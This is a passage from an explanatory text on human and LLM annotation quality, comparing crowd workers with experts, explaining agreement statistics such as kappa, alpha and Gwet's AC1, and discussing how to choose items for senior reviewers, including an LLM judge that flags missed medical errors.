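The expert also had a large head start, revising existing labels while the crowd and the students started from scratch. Those labels came from an earlier version of the dataset, which the expert had already worked on as a curator. The expert left 1,333 of them unchanged, corrected 92 and deleted 10. The expert and the test set also followed the same updated guidelines, so part of the advantage may be familiarity with the project's conventions. On the exact-words task, the overall difference that Donhauser and colleagues report as statistically significant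 is between the crowd and the students. Their results support paying for someone who knows the labelling rules well, but one person's revisions can't establish how well experts would label from scratch.

### Judging empathy and opinion

Empathy is a harder test because the correct label is less obvious. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) took 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three experts rated the helper's replies on 21 questions, such as whether the helper dismissed the other person's feelings. The questions came from four published or new schemes. The crowd's rating for each conversation was the average of one to eleven workers' ratings.

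The typical agreement between two experts was 0.58, on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Agreement between the crowd's average and the experts' median was 0.33. The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its detailed results support the higher figure. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. When a helper wrote that "we all wish things were different", the experts considered it dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. Four crowd workers each interpreted the remark differently, and one thought it validated the person's emotions.

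Averaging more workers' judgments did not close the gap with the experts. If the workers had just been careless in different ways, a larger group should have moved closer to the experts, which suggests that the two groups were applying different standards. Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary readers gave helpers credit for good intentions, while the experts judged the words against theories of supportive communication.

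This gap doesn't show that the crowd was wrong. For six questions, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had shared their problems, and the crowd agreed with them more (0.33) than the experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues point out that the crowd and the people seeking support may both have been generous, which would make their ratings look alike. Even so, a company has some reason to prefer the crowd if it wants to know whether users feel heard, though it should ask the experts if it wants replies that meet a professional standard.

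All three experts co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another, so they probably shared more assumptions than three experts chosen at random, which may have raised their agreement. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.60 agreement with the experts' median, but its instructions included three examples with expert scores from each dataset, so it had direct evidence of the experts' standard.

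Some individual questions do not fit the scheme. Whether a helper gave unsolicited advice should be fairly easy to see in the text, and pairs of experts mostly agreed about it, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.70. Yet the crowd's agreement with them was only 0.33. The workers may have put in less effort, as the researchers acknowledge, or they may have used the five-point scale differently. The crowd did better on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, agreeing with the experts' median at 0.70, while the experts agreed with each other at between 0.35 and 0.56. A median is steadier than one person's rating, which may explain part of this difference, but the result still shows that a crowd label can fall well within the range of expert opinion.

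Training does not always produce agreement either. For *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues spent a semester teaching 24 linguistics students a theory of how speakers express opinions. Two students then labelled each of 22 TED talks, marking whether each sentence expressed an evaluation and, if so, whether it concerned feelings, people's conduct or the quality of things. A senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences to provide reference labels.

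Agreement was low throughout. The students' average Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was 0.38 on whether a sentence was evaluative and about 0.2 on each of the three types of evaluation. Adding the senior researcher's labels made little difference. Labels from three language models matched the senior researcher's more closely than the students' did on the types of evaluation, but the models' highest average was only 0.47.

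The students disagreed partly because the guideline did not say whether to label what a sentence stated outright or what it implied. One student classed "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as a judgment of conduct, while another thought it described the quality of a thing. They had no chance to discuss their disagreements after labelling. Most were also working in a second or third language, and some were probably tired or uninterested, but the students with excellent English disagreed as well. A semester of theory did not make up for the lack of a rule that covered the case, and detailed rules had raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

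The study included no crowd workers, so it doesn't show whether the training helped compared with no training. It also had only one senior researcher, so the reference labels are one person's judgment.

### An audit of two preference datasets

For people who build reward models, preference labels are the most direct test of how crowd workers and experts compare. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between pairs of answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. Jha's figures deserve some caution because the paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who promises to release the code once the paper is accepted.

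The two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the "expert label" for half the dataset depends entirely on a tie-breaking rule. The expert and crowd labels named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items, depending on the rule.

To avoid choosing a rule for split pairs, Jha looked at the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The expert and crowd labels still differed on 23.6% of these items. They named opposite winners on 9.2% of the items, and in the other disagreements one pair declared a tie while the other chose a winner. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum because these items are probably easier than the others. But treating every split pair as a tie gives the lower figure of 2.5%, so whether 9.2% is a minimum also depends on how the labels are counted.

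A pair of experts and a pair of crowd workers can reach opposite verdicts by chance, even if both groups want the same things from a chatbot. Suppose that 80% of both experts and crowd workers prefer answer A to answer B. Two reviewers from either group will both choose A with probability 0.64 and both choose B with probability 0.04. If each pair is unanimous, the two pairs will name opposite winners about 11% of the time (2 × 0.64 × 0.04, divided by 0.68²). This is more than 9.2%, with no difference between the pools. Separating the effect of expertise from chance would require comparing the first pair of crowd workers with a second pair on the same items, and MultiPref has only one pair from each pool.

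Jha's other dataset, a set of human votes on chatbot answers called MT-Bench, gave a similar result. The people who built the benchmark and the experts they recruited rated some of the same items. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Both groups had a claim to expertise, yet they contradicted each other about as often as MultiPref's experts contradicted its crowd workers.

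These disagreements did not change the models' ranking. Jha ranked the six models in each dataset by how often reviewers preferred their answers, and the order was the same whichever group supplied the labels. In MultiPref, using crowd labels instead of expert labels changed a model's win rate by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. Errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out over thousands of comparisons, and most of the models were far enough apart to keep their ranks.

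A longer list would have been less stable. Two neighbouring models swap places when the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The closest pair in MultiPref was 0.8 points apart and so had a 38% chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the six models would move was 28%. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the chance would be 86%, and with twenty it would be almost certain. These projections assume that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, which six models are too few to check. Real leaderboards often have models packed more closely together, which would make swaps more likely.

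Jha conjectures that reviewers' errors would harm a reward model more than a published ranking, but did not train a reward model to test this. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so picking the opposite winner on one item would give it contradictory training data even if the errors balance across the dataset.

The audit includes a test of LLM judges, which developers often validate by reporting how often they agree with humans. Jha gave three judges, two from Qwen and one from Google, a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. On items where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, all three agreed more with the crowd's label than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The judge with the largest gap agreed with the crowd 53.8% of the time and with the experts 46.9%.

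The judges' lean toward crowd preferences is less certain than these figures suggest. In Jha's main preplanned analysis, which included every item, the gaps were between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the margin of error reached zero. The judges also reversed their verdicts on between 24% and 45% of items when the answers swapped places. Jha suggests that the models may have learned crowd tastes from their training data, which companies often buy from crowd workers, but could not check the source of that data. A developer who reports that a judge agrees with humans should at least say which humans and whether they agreed with each other.

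## Measuring agreement within and between layers

Studies of reviewers report agreement using several statistics, including kappa, alpha and correlation, and agreement on the same labels can look excellent on one statistic and poor on another. Suppose two first-pass reviewers independently check the same 1,000 chatbot answers and flag any that contain a factual error.

| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B doesn't flag | Total |
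|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Reviewer A doesn't flag | 50 | 860 | 910 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Five statistics are in common use, and four of them apply to this table. The intraclass correlation needs numerical ratings.

| Statistic | Formula | Data it suits | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | *A* = matching labels ÷ all items | Categories, two reviewers | 0.90 |
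| Cohen's kappa | (*A* − *C*) ÷ (1 − *C*) | Categories, two reviewers who both label every item | 0.39 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (*D* ÷ *E*) | Categories, ranks or numbers, any number of reviewers, gaps allowed | 0.39 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (*A* − *G*) ÷ (1 − *G*) | Categories, two or more reviewers, gaps allowed | 0.88 |
| Intraclass correlation | *V*(items) ÷ [*V*(items) + *V*(reviewers) + *V*(noise)] | Numerical ratings, two or more reviewers | – |

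**Raw agreement** is useful for planning a senior reviewer's workload. If every disagreement goes to her, she will receive 100 answers. But most of the 0.90 agreement comes from the 860 answers that neither reviewer flagged.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for chance with *C*, the agreement the two reviewers would reach if each kept their own flagging rate but chose answers at random. Each flags 9%, so they would both flag an answer with probability 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081, and both pass it with probability 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.8281. *C* is the sum, 0.8362. Their observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.8362) ÷ (1 − 0.8362), or 0.39, which means they covered 39% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which Röttger and colleagues used, extends the idea to more than two reviewers.

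**Krippendorff's alpha** compares the observed disagreement, *D*, with the disagreement expected by chance, *E*. Here they are 0.10 and about 0.164. With two reviewers and no missing labels, alpha is almost the same as kappa. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that alpha has the advantage of handling missing labels and different types of data. That makes it practical for crowd work, where few people label every item. For numerical ratings, alpha usually uses the squared difference between two scores, so a large disagreement counts more than a small one.

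The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. If reviewers rate the tone of many replies from 0 to 100, and 60% of the variance comes from the replies, 20% from some reviewers being harsher than others and 20% from noise, the ICC is 0.60. A team that only cares about the order of the replies can leave harshness out of the formula, which gives 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. An ordinary correlation also ignores harshness, so two reviewers correlate perfectly even if one always scores ten points lower than the other. James lists six versions of the ICC, so a report should name the one it used.

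**Gwet's AC1** has the same form as kappa but uses a different chance term, *G*. With two categories, *G* is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of items flagged. Here *G* is 2 × 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.1638, which gives an AC1 of 0.88. With *q* categories, *G* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all categories, divided by *q* − 1.

### Why rare errors pull kappa and AC1 apart

If the two reviewers had each flagged half the answers and still agreed on 90%, the chance term would be 0.5 for both kappa and AC1, and both statistics would be 0.80. As flags become rarer, kappa's chance term rises towards 1, while AC1's falls towards 0. In the example, the chance term is 0.84 for kappa and 0.16 for AC1, so the same labels give a kappa of 0.39 and an AC1 of 0.88.

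The statistician Kilem Gwet defends his formula, AC1, in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*. He objects that kappa treats every label as a possible guess, although reviewers judge textbook cases with little doubt and guess only on hard ones. He therefore argues that chance agreement should come only from the hard cases. Nobody knows which cases those are, so AC1 estimates their share from how evenly the labels are split. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance term cannot exceed 0.5.

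*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out a simple version of this idea, in which reviewers always get easy items right and flip a fair coin on hard ones. It also argues that Gwet's formula gives a biased estimate under that model. The invented example fits the model badly. If the 100 disagreements came from coin flips, the flips should also have produced about 100 agreements, including about 50 joint flags. The table has only 40 joint flags, even counting any for obvious errors. Reviewers who are unsure whether an answer is wrong probably pass it more than half the time.

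Vach and Gerke (2023) raise a more serious objection in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that *G* equals the rate at which two independent reviewers with the same flagging rate would *disagree*, which is a strange thing to subtract from an agreement rate. As a result, AC1 can be high even when the reviewers' flags match no more often than chance. If the two reviewers each flagged 90 answers at random, kappa would be about 0 and AC1 would be 0.80. If they never flagged the same answer, kappa would be −0.10 and AC1 would still be 0.78. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a study of software that detects seizures in newborns, found the same problem in simulations. AC1 stayed above 0.90 even when every example of the rare class was missed, while kappa fell to zero.

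Kappa can also fail when one label dominates. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, reports kappas as low as 0.000 despite high raw agreement. This happened where one annotator gave the common label to every item, which always makes kappa zero. If both annotators do so, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined, though AC1 still has a value, as *ragR* (2026) points out. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compares human and model judgments of search results within small clusters. It uses AC1 as its main measure because kappa falls towards zero in clusters where nearly every label is the same.

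In such cases, a kappa of zero means the sample contains no evidence that the reviewers can pick out the same rare items. It doesn't show that they are careless. Labeling more examples of the rare category is a better remedy than switching to AC1, which doesn't supply the missing evidence.

The right figure depends on what the team wants to know:

- To estimate how many items will go to senior reviewers, report raw agreement.
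- To find out whether reviewers recognise the same errors, report kappa or alpha with the full table of counts. Add the share of one reviewer's flags that the other also raised, here 40 of 90, or 44%.
- To compare overall agreement across subsets where kappa is undefined or jumps about, AC1 can help, provided that the report gives raw agreement and kappa too and nobody reads AC1 as evidence that reviewers catch rare errors.

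Raw agreement also helps interpret a low kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports it beside alpha and kappa because some of its safety questions get "no" almost every time. Readers can then see whether kappa is low because the judges often disagree, or because they rarely disagree but give almost no "yes" labels.

Raw agreement and kappa can both be high. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), annotators classified security papers by what each one measured. They agreed on 89.8% of labels, almost the same rate as the invented reviewers, but their kappa was 0.87. These figures imply that chance agreement was only about 23%, which is low because the labels were spread over more categories.

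### Why agreement is not correctness

None of these statistics depends on whether the labels are correct. If some of the 860 unflagged answers give a wrong dose that neither reviewer knew enough to notice, each one still counts as an agreement.

Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) make this case in *Beyond Agreement* for educational data, where researchers label, for instance, a tutor's moves in a conversation. They argue that high agreement can hide shallow labels and encourage premature consensus, and cite work that found this especially among annotators who share a bias or lack subject knowledge. James cites evidence that tight deadlines push people towards superficial judgments, which could also raise agreement for the wrong reason. For example, two hurried reviewers may both pass an answer because it is neatly formatted.

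Discussion can also inflate agreement figures. Thomas and colleagues describe a project in which two experts independently judged whether texts were factually consistent, then discussed their disagreements. Their Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.486 before the discussion to 0.851 afterwards. Thomas and colleagues treat the increase as a gain in reliability, and the final labels may well be better. But only the first figure measures how consistently the experts judged alone, and another pair might have agreed on different answers after discussion. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports a kappa of 1.00 for fifteen fields, but cautions that annotators entered that text by consensus and that the figure is not an independent estimate of reliability.

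Low agreement can come from a gap in the guideline, like the one over "urgent", even when the labelers are careful. Replacing them would waste money if the next pair worked from the same guideline. A vague guideline can also produce high agreement if everyone happens to fill the gap with the same assumption.

To find out whether labels are right, a team needs evidence from outside the group that made them. Thomas and colleagues suggest checking whether the labels predict something else that matters. In one of their studies, trainee tutors answered open and multiple-choice questions on the same skills. Human grades for the open answers correlated with the multiple-choice scores at 0.42, and grades from the language model LearnLM correlated at 0.48. With 88 participants, that difference is too small to show that the model graded better. The study does show how to test graders without treating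 any of them as the standard, although the multiple-choice questions may not measure everything the open answers do.

Some changes to the rating task improve both agreement and accuracy. Thomas and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Henkel and Hills in which raters chose the better of two student answers instead of categorizing each one. On short reading-comprehension answers, alpha rose from 0.66 to 0.80 and accuracy rose by 13%. The accuracy gain makes the result persuasive, because a simpler question could have raised alpha without improving the labels.

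### Sources of disagreement

A kappa of 0.39 doesn't show why reviewers differ. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method from psychology and survey research that treats each label as an imperfect measurement. They separate four sources of variation, each of which could affect the blood-pressure reply:

- **Item difficulty.** The reply is borderline, so anyone might struggle with it.
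- **Reviewer tendencies.** One reviewer is lenient about everything, or lacks medical knowledge, and her labels show it across many items.
- **Situational noise.** A reviewer marks the reply "unsafe" in the morning but would have marked it "safe" at the end of a tiring shift.
- **Interpretation.** One reviewer sincerely takes "urgent" to mean within the hour and another takes it to mean by tomorrow. Each would give the same label again next week.

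In the basic version of the model, every item has one true label, and a reviewer's error is the sum of the first three sources. The extended version adds interpretation by letting the true label differ from person to person. A team can't separate these sources if two reviewers label each item once. It needs several people to label the same items and at least some of them to label an item twice.

Chew and colleagues tested the model on a dataset with this structure. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

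Whether errors varied more between items or between people depended on how the researchers defined an error. When they treated the consensus label as correct, error rates varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale), and less between people (0.30) and occasions (0.22). The odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, although the researchers identified those items partly from the same labels. When they counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the variation between people rose to 1.19 and the variation between items fell to 0.05. Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items. They seem to have thought their readings were sound, even where others disagreed.

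Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe this dataset better than a single shared truth, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. When they analysed which annotators accepted whose labels, differences between items (0.97) were nearly as large as differences in how strict the judges were (1.08), and a strict judge doesn't necessarily hold a different interpretation. Some pairs of annotators accepted each other's labels more consistently than others (0.48), but there were only four annotators. The researchers also warn that a pair might agree because they share a shortcut, such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences.

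### Comparing two pools

Some of the disagreement between first-pass and senior reviewers may come from inconsistency within each group, as in Jha's audit. To correct for this, *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) extends Cohen's kappa to compare two pools that have labelled the same items.

Their cross-kappa has the same form as alpha, 1 − (*D* ÷ *E*), but each comparison pairs a label from one pool with a label from the other. *D* is the average disagreement between paired labels for the same item, and *E* is the average disagreement across all such pairs, regardless of item. If each pool supplies one categorical label per item, the result is Cohen's kappa.

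Cross-kappa will be low whenever either pool is inconsistent, so Wong and colleagues divide it by the two pools' own reliabilities:

corrected cross-kappa = cross-kappa ÷ √(reliability of pool X × reliability of pool Y)

A corrected value near 1 means the pools differ from each other no more than their members differ among themselves. A value near 0 means the pools apply the label to different items.

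Wong and colleagues tried this on four million judgments of facial expressions. Workers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the same videos using the same form.

| Emotion | Pools | Within each pool | Between pools | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
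| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Checking agreement only inside each layer can miss disagreement between layers. For contentment, workers were fairly consistent within each city, yet the two cities had no detectable agreement. For awe, the low agreement between cities mostly reflects the low agreement within them. But the correction divides by a very small number, so it magnifies errors. If agreement between cities had been 0.06 instead of 0.08, the corrected value would have been about 0.50.

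The same calculation works for crowd workers and senior reviewers. Suppose crowd workers agree with one another at 0.36, pharmacists at 0.64, and a crowd worker and a pharmacist at 0.40. The corrected figure is 0.40 ÷ √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.83, so the two groups apply mostly the same standard and the crowd is just less consistent. Wong and colleagues also suggest dividing by the experts' reliability alone, which gives 0.40 ÷ 0.64 = 0.63. This is a better guide to whether one crowd worker could replace one pharmacist, because it doesn't correct for the crowd's inconsistency.

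Wong and colleagues recommend having trusted reviewers relabel a random subset of a crowd's items, with at least two labels per item. A pipeline with only one senior reviewer can't use the method, because there is no way to measure how consistent senior judgments are. Wong and colleagues also suggest investigating when crowd workers agree with each other much more than the trusted reviewers do, since the workers may have colluded or the guideline may have oversimplified the task. They haven't yet established how cross-kappa behaves when one category is very rare, so a team that labels rare errors should also look at the counts.

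The correction also applies to older comparisons. Wong and colleagues point out that Snow and colleagues didn't adjust their correlations between experts and crowd workers for inconsistency within each group, so those figures may be strongly biased.

### One person's label and an average

Many projects train on the average of several ratings per item but report how well individual reviewers agree. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that this measures the wrong thing. If the model learns from the average, teams should measure how close that average would be to a second one from new people rating the same items.

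For averages of numerical ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the answer. If one person's ratings have an ICC of *r*, the average of *k* people's ratings has a reliability of:

*kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Suppose the ICC for a single rating of the tone of chatbot replies is 0.40. Averaging three people's ratings gives 1.2 ÷ 1.8 = 0.67, and averaging six gives 2.4 ÷ 3 = 0.80. Doubling the group to twelve gives only 0.89, so each extra rating adds less than the one before.

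Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on WordSim-353, a set of word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. A single person's ratings had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of all 13 had a reliability of 0.95. The researchers then had crowd workers rate every pair again in two rounds, with 13 ratings per pair in each round. The reliability between the two rounds was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for averages. With two ratings per pair, the formula predicted well how reliability would change as more ratings were averaged, so a team can run a small pilot before deciding how many people to pay.

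The formula doesn't apply to majority votes on yes-or-no labels, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent that does. A team can instead collect two complete sets of votes on a sample of items, take the majority in each set and calculate kappa between the two majorities.

The difference between individual and averaged reliability matters when a senior reviewer overrules an average. If one senior reviewer's tone ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the average of three crowd workers' ratings, each with a reliability of 0.40, is slightly more repeatable than hers. Her ratings might still be more accurate, because averaging doesn't remove mistakes the crowd workers share. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both individual and averaged reliability, because the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the data.

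### Where the cut-offs come from

Many projects treat a kappa of 0.6 as a pass mark. This threshold comes from a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. They called values up to 0.20 slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics* notes that they recommended the scale as a useful guide but acknowledged that its divisions were arbitrary.

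On this scale, the invented reviewers' kappa of 0.39 is "fair" and their AC1 of 0.88 would be "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke say nobody should apply the scale to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* contains the same advice. A team that switches from kappa to AC1 and keeps the same pass mark lowers its standard. The ICC has separate conventions, and James reports that medical researchers often ask for at least 0.75.

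Even when the same agreement statistic is used throughout, a fixed passing threshold can fail good reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their agreement score will depend heavily on what share of the answers contain errors.

| Statistic | Half the answers contain an error | One answer in 20 contains an error |
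|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| AC1 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both columns, but when errors are rare, their kappa is lower and their AC1 is much higher. A kappa from one dataset is therefore a poor standard for another.

Kappa estimates are also less precise when the sample is small. With 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the invented kappa of 0.39 runs from about 0.29 to 0.49. With 100 answers and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.1 to 0.7, a range that extends from "slight" to "substantial" agreement.

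Wong and colleagues argue that the scale suited an earlier kind of project, in which two graduate students applied detailed guidelines to balanced data. Crowds are more varied, and many current tasks are subjective or concern rare events. Wong and colleagues cite reliabilities of 0.2 to 0.4 for judgments of toxic comments and 0.3 to 0.5 for user preferences. Rejecting all data with reliability below 0.6 would exclude most data of this kind, including labels that accurately record public disagreement.

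Abandoning pass marks also has a drawback, because a required threshold at least makes people measure agreement. Wong and colleagues note that the creators of several widely used datasets, including the image collection ImageNet, never reported reliability. They propose instead that trusted reviewers label a sample of the same items, so that the crowd's agreement can be compared with theirs. If experts with a clear guideline reach only 0.45, a crowd at 0.42 may be doing as well as the task allows, provided the corrected cross-kappa is also high. If the experts reach 0.85, the same 0.42 suggests the crowd needs better instructions, more training or different people.

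## Choosing which items senior reviewers see

Most two-layer projects accept a label when the first-pass reviewers agree on it and escalate the item when they don't. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* applied this rule to about 200,000 Bangla comments on the July–August 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. Two of 14 undergraduates, all native speakers familiar with the events, labelled each comment positive, neutral or negative. They agreed on 78.4% of comments. The other 21.6%, about 43,000, each went to one of ten senior validators. The hardest 3.1% of those, roughly 1,300, then went to a panel of three.

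The rule takes little effort to apply, needs no extra information, and saved the validators from reviewing more than 150,000 comments. But it misses comments that both students got wrong in the same way. One comment in the dataset, "Ah, what a matter of pride!", responds to the prime minister's remark that a former servant of hers now owned four billion taka. It is sarcastic, so the right label is "negative". If both students had taken it at face value, it would have entered the dataset as "positive".

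The team did run an audit, in which two validators who had taken no part in adjudication relabelled 2,000 comments without seeing the final labels. They matched 94.2% of those labels, but the team reported only this combined figure. If the sample had the usual mix, the students had agreed on about 1,570 of the comments and a validator had settled the other 430. The 116 mismatches could all be in the first group, which would mean an error rate of about 7% among unescalated labels, or all in the second, in which case the students' agreed labels were fine and 27% of the validators' decisions were open to dispute. These two cases need different fixes. The project kept the students' original labels, so it could report the two rates separately without any more labelling.

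### Errors that both reviewers pass

In the earlier example, two first-pass reviewers checked 1,000 chatbot answers for factual errors. Both flagged 40 answers, they disagreed about 100, and both passed 860. Under the usual rule, senior reviewers see only the 100 disputed answers. Suppose they find errors in 70. The project then labels 110 answers as errors, those 70 plus the 40 that both first-pass reviewers flagged.

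To audit the rest, the seniors also judge all 40 answers that both reviewers flagged and a random 100 of the 860 that both passed.

| First-pass result | Answers | Senior judgments | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flagged | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Both flagged | 40 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Neither flagged | 860 | 100 | 10 | 86 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 116 | 192 |

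If 10% of the sampled answers contain an error, about 86 of the 860 do. Because the sample has only 100 answers, the 95% interval for that 10% runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%, or 47 to 150 hidden errors. The usual rule labelled 110 errors, of which 106 were real. Adding those 106 to the 86 gives a best estimate of 192 errors in the whole set, so the rule found a little over half.

The audit takes 240 senior judgments instead of the 1,000 needed to check everything. It measures the problem but doesn't fix it, so about 76 hidden errors are still in the data, labelled as sound. Even if the seniors had found no errors in their 100 answers, there could still have been about 25 among the 860.

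Without the audit, the first-pass reviewers look much better than they are. Suppose each reviewer correctly flagged 35 answers that the other had passed. Each would then have caught 75 of 110 errors (68%) according to the usual rule's labels, but 71 of 192 (37%) according to the audit's estimate.

A team can estimate the number of hidden errors without an audit, from how far the reviewers' correct flags overlap, but the estimate will be too low. Ecologists count animals this way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Reviewers A and B each found 71 errors, and 36 of these were the same, so B found about half of A's errors. If she found half of all errors, the total would be about 140, and both reviewers would have missed only 34. This method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. The estimate is too low because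 some errors are hard for everybody to find, as Hosking and colleagues showed with answers written in an authoritative tone.

One weakness of the audit is that it assumes the seniors are correct. If they wrongly reject 3 in every 100 sound answers, about three of the ten errors in the random sample are false alarms, and the estimate of hidden errors falls from 86 to 62. Even a small false-alarm rate matters because most of the 860 answers are sound. Having another senior reviewer judge those ten answers is a quick way to check for false alarms.

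### Reasons to escalate an item

Disagreement is one trigger among several, and each leaves a different gap.

| Trigger | Items that go to senior reviewers | Errors left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Those on which first-pass reviewers differ | Mistakes the reviewers share |
| Low confidence | Those a reviewer or model is unsure about | Confident mistakes |
| High stakes | Those where a wrong label would do most harm | Mistakes on ordinary items |
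| A machine's objection | Those where an LLM judge disputes the label | Mistakes the judge makes too |
| Random draw | A sample chosen by chance | Nearly all those outside the sample |

Low confidence is easy to record. The Bangladeshi project asked its students to score their confidence in every label from 0 to 1, and 12.7% of labels scored below 0.7. The team published the scores so that later users could filter the data, but did not report whether low-confidence labels were wrong more often. A project can't know whether sending low-confidence labels to senior reviewers is worth their time until it has checked this.

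A model's confidence can be misleading. The same team examined 2,789 comments that BanglaBERT, a Bangla language model trained on the dataset, had misclassified. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 0.977. At least three-quarters of the errors must therefore have had a confidence above 0.9, so a rule that escalated only comments below 0.9 would have missed most of them. The team suggests adjusting the model's confidence by topic, because its errors clustered around a few political themes.

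High stakes are a reason to send an answer to a senior reviewer even when an error is unlikely. In the 1,000-answer example, an answer that both reviewers passed has about a 10% chance of being wrong, so a senior reviewer would have to judge about ten such answers to catch one error. That is probably not worth the effort for answers about the history of aspirin, but it probably is for answers that give a child's dose. The team can apply this rule before anyone labels the item, since the stakes depend on the subject of the question. But it must decide in advance which subjects count as high-stakes, and an answer on a subject that seemed harmless may still contain a harmful error.

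A random draw is the only trigger in the table that lets a team estimate how many errors remain, though it is a poor way to find them. The other triggers select items based on how likely or how harmful an error is, so the error rate among the selected items is not a reliable estimate of the rate among the rest. A project therefore needs a random draw alongside any other triggers it uses.

### Using an LLM judge to find missed errors

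*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) combined human disagreement with a machine's objections and measured what each contributed. Its dataset, MDHJudgments, contains 541 chatbot answers to medical questions related to cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Of these, 140 came from a prompt designed to make the chatbot insert a factual error. The first-pass reviewers were six AI researchers, six students training for medical professions and eight medical experts. Each reviewer rated an answer as a whole, then checked it section by section. A section was usually a paragraph or list item, and at least two reviewers checked each of the 1,741 sections in the main analysis.

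The reviewers seldom flagged an error. They disagreed about 402 sections, unanimously found an error in six, and unanimously passed the other 1,333. The usual rule would have accepted those 1,333 as correct.

Cecil and Freedman had GPT-5 check the sections too, with a warning in its prompt that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one. They then escalated 834 sections:

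- 402 on which first-pass reviewers disagreed
- 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged
- 35 that should have contained a planted error but that nobody had flagged
- 8 that first-pass reviewers had flagged and GPT-5 had passed

General practitioners and fact-checkers separately adjudicated every escalated section. The general practitioners, paid $130 an hour, relied on what they already knew, while the fact-checkers, paid about $30 an hour, had to look for a published source. The general practitioners found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596, excluding sections on which two adjudicators of the same kind disagreed.

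GPT-5 had flagged 592 of the 834 sections, and the doctors rejected only about 62 of those flags. GPT-5 alone had flagged 389 of the sections. Even if all the rejected flags were among these, the doctors still confirmed about 327 errors that escalation on disagreement would have missed.

The next table shows how the reviewers and models scored against labels that combine the adjudicators' decisions with the unanimous first-pass ones. Recall is the share of labelled errors that a reviewer or model flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

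| | Recall, doctors' labels | Recall, fact-checkers' labels | Precision, doctors' labels | Precision, fact-checkers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One first-pass reviewer | 21% | 20% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-5, original run | 71% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-5, new runs | 67% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
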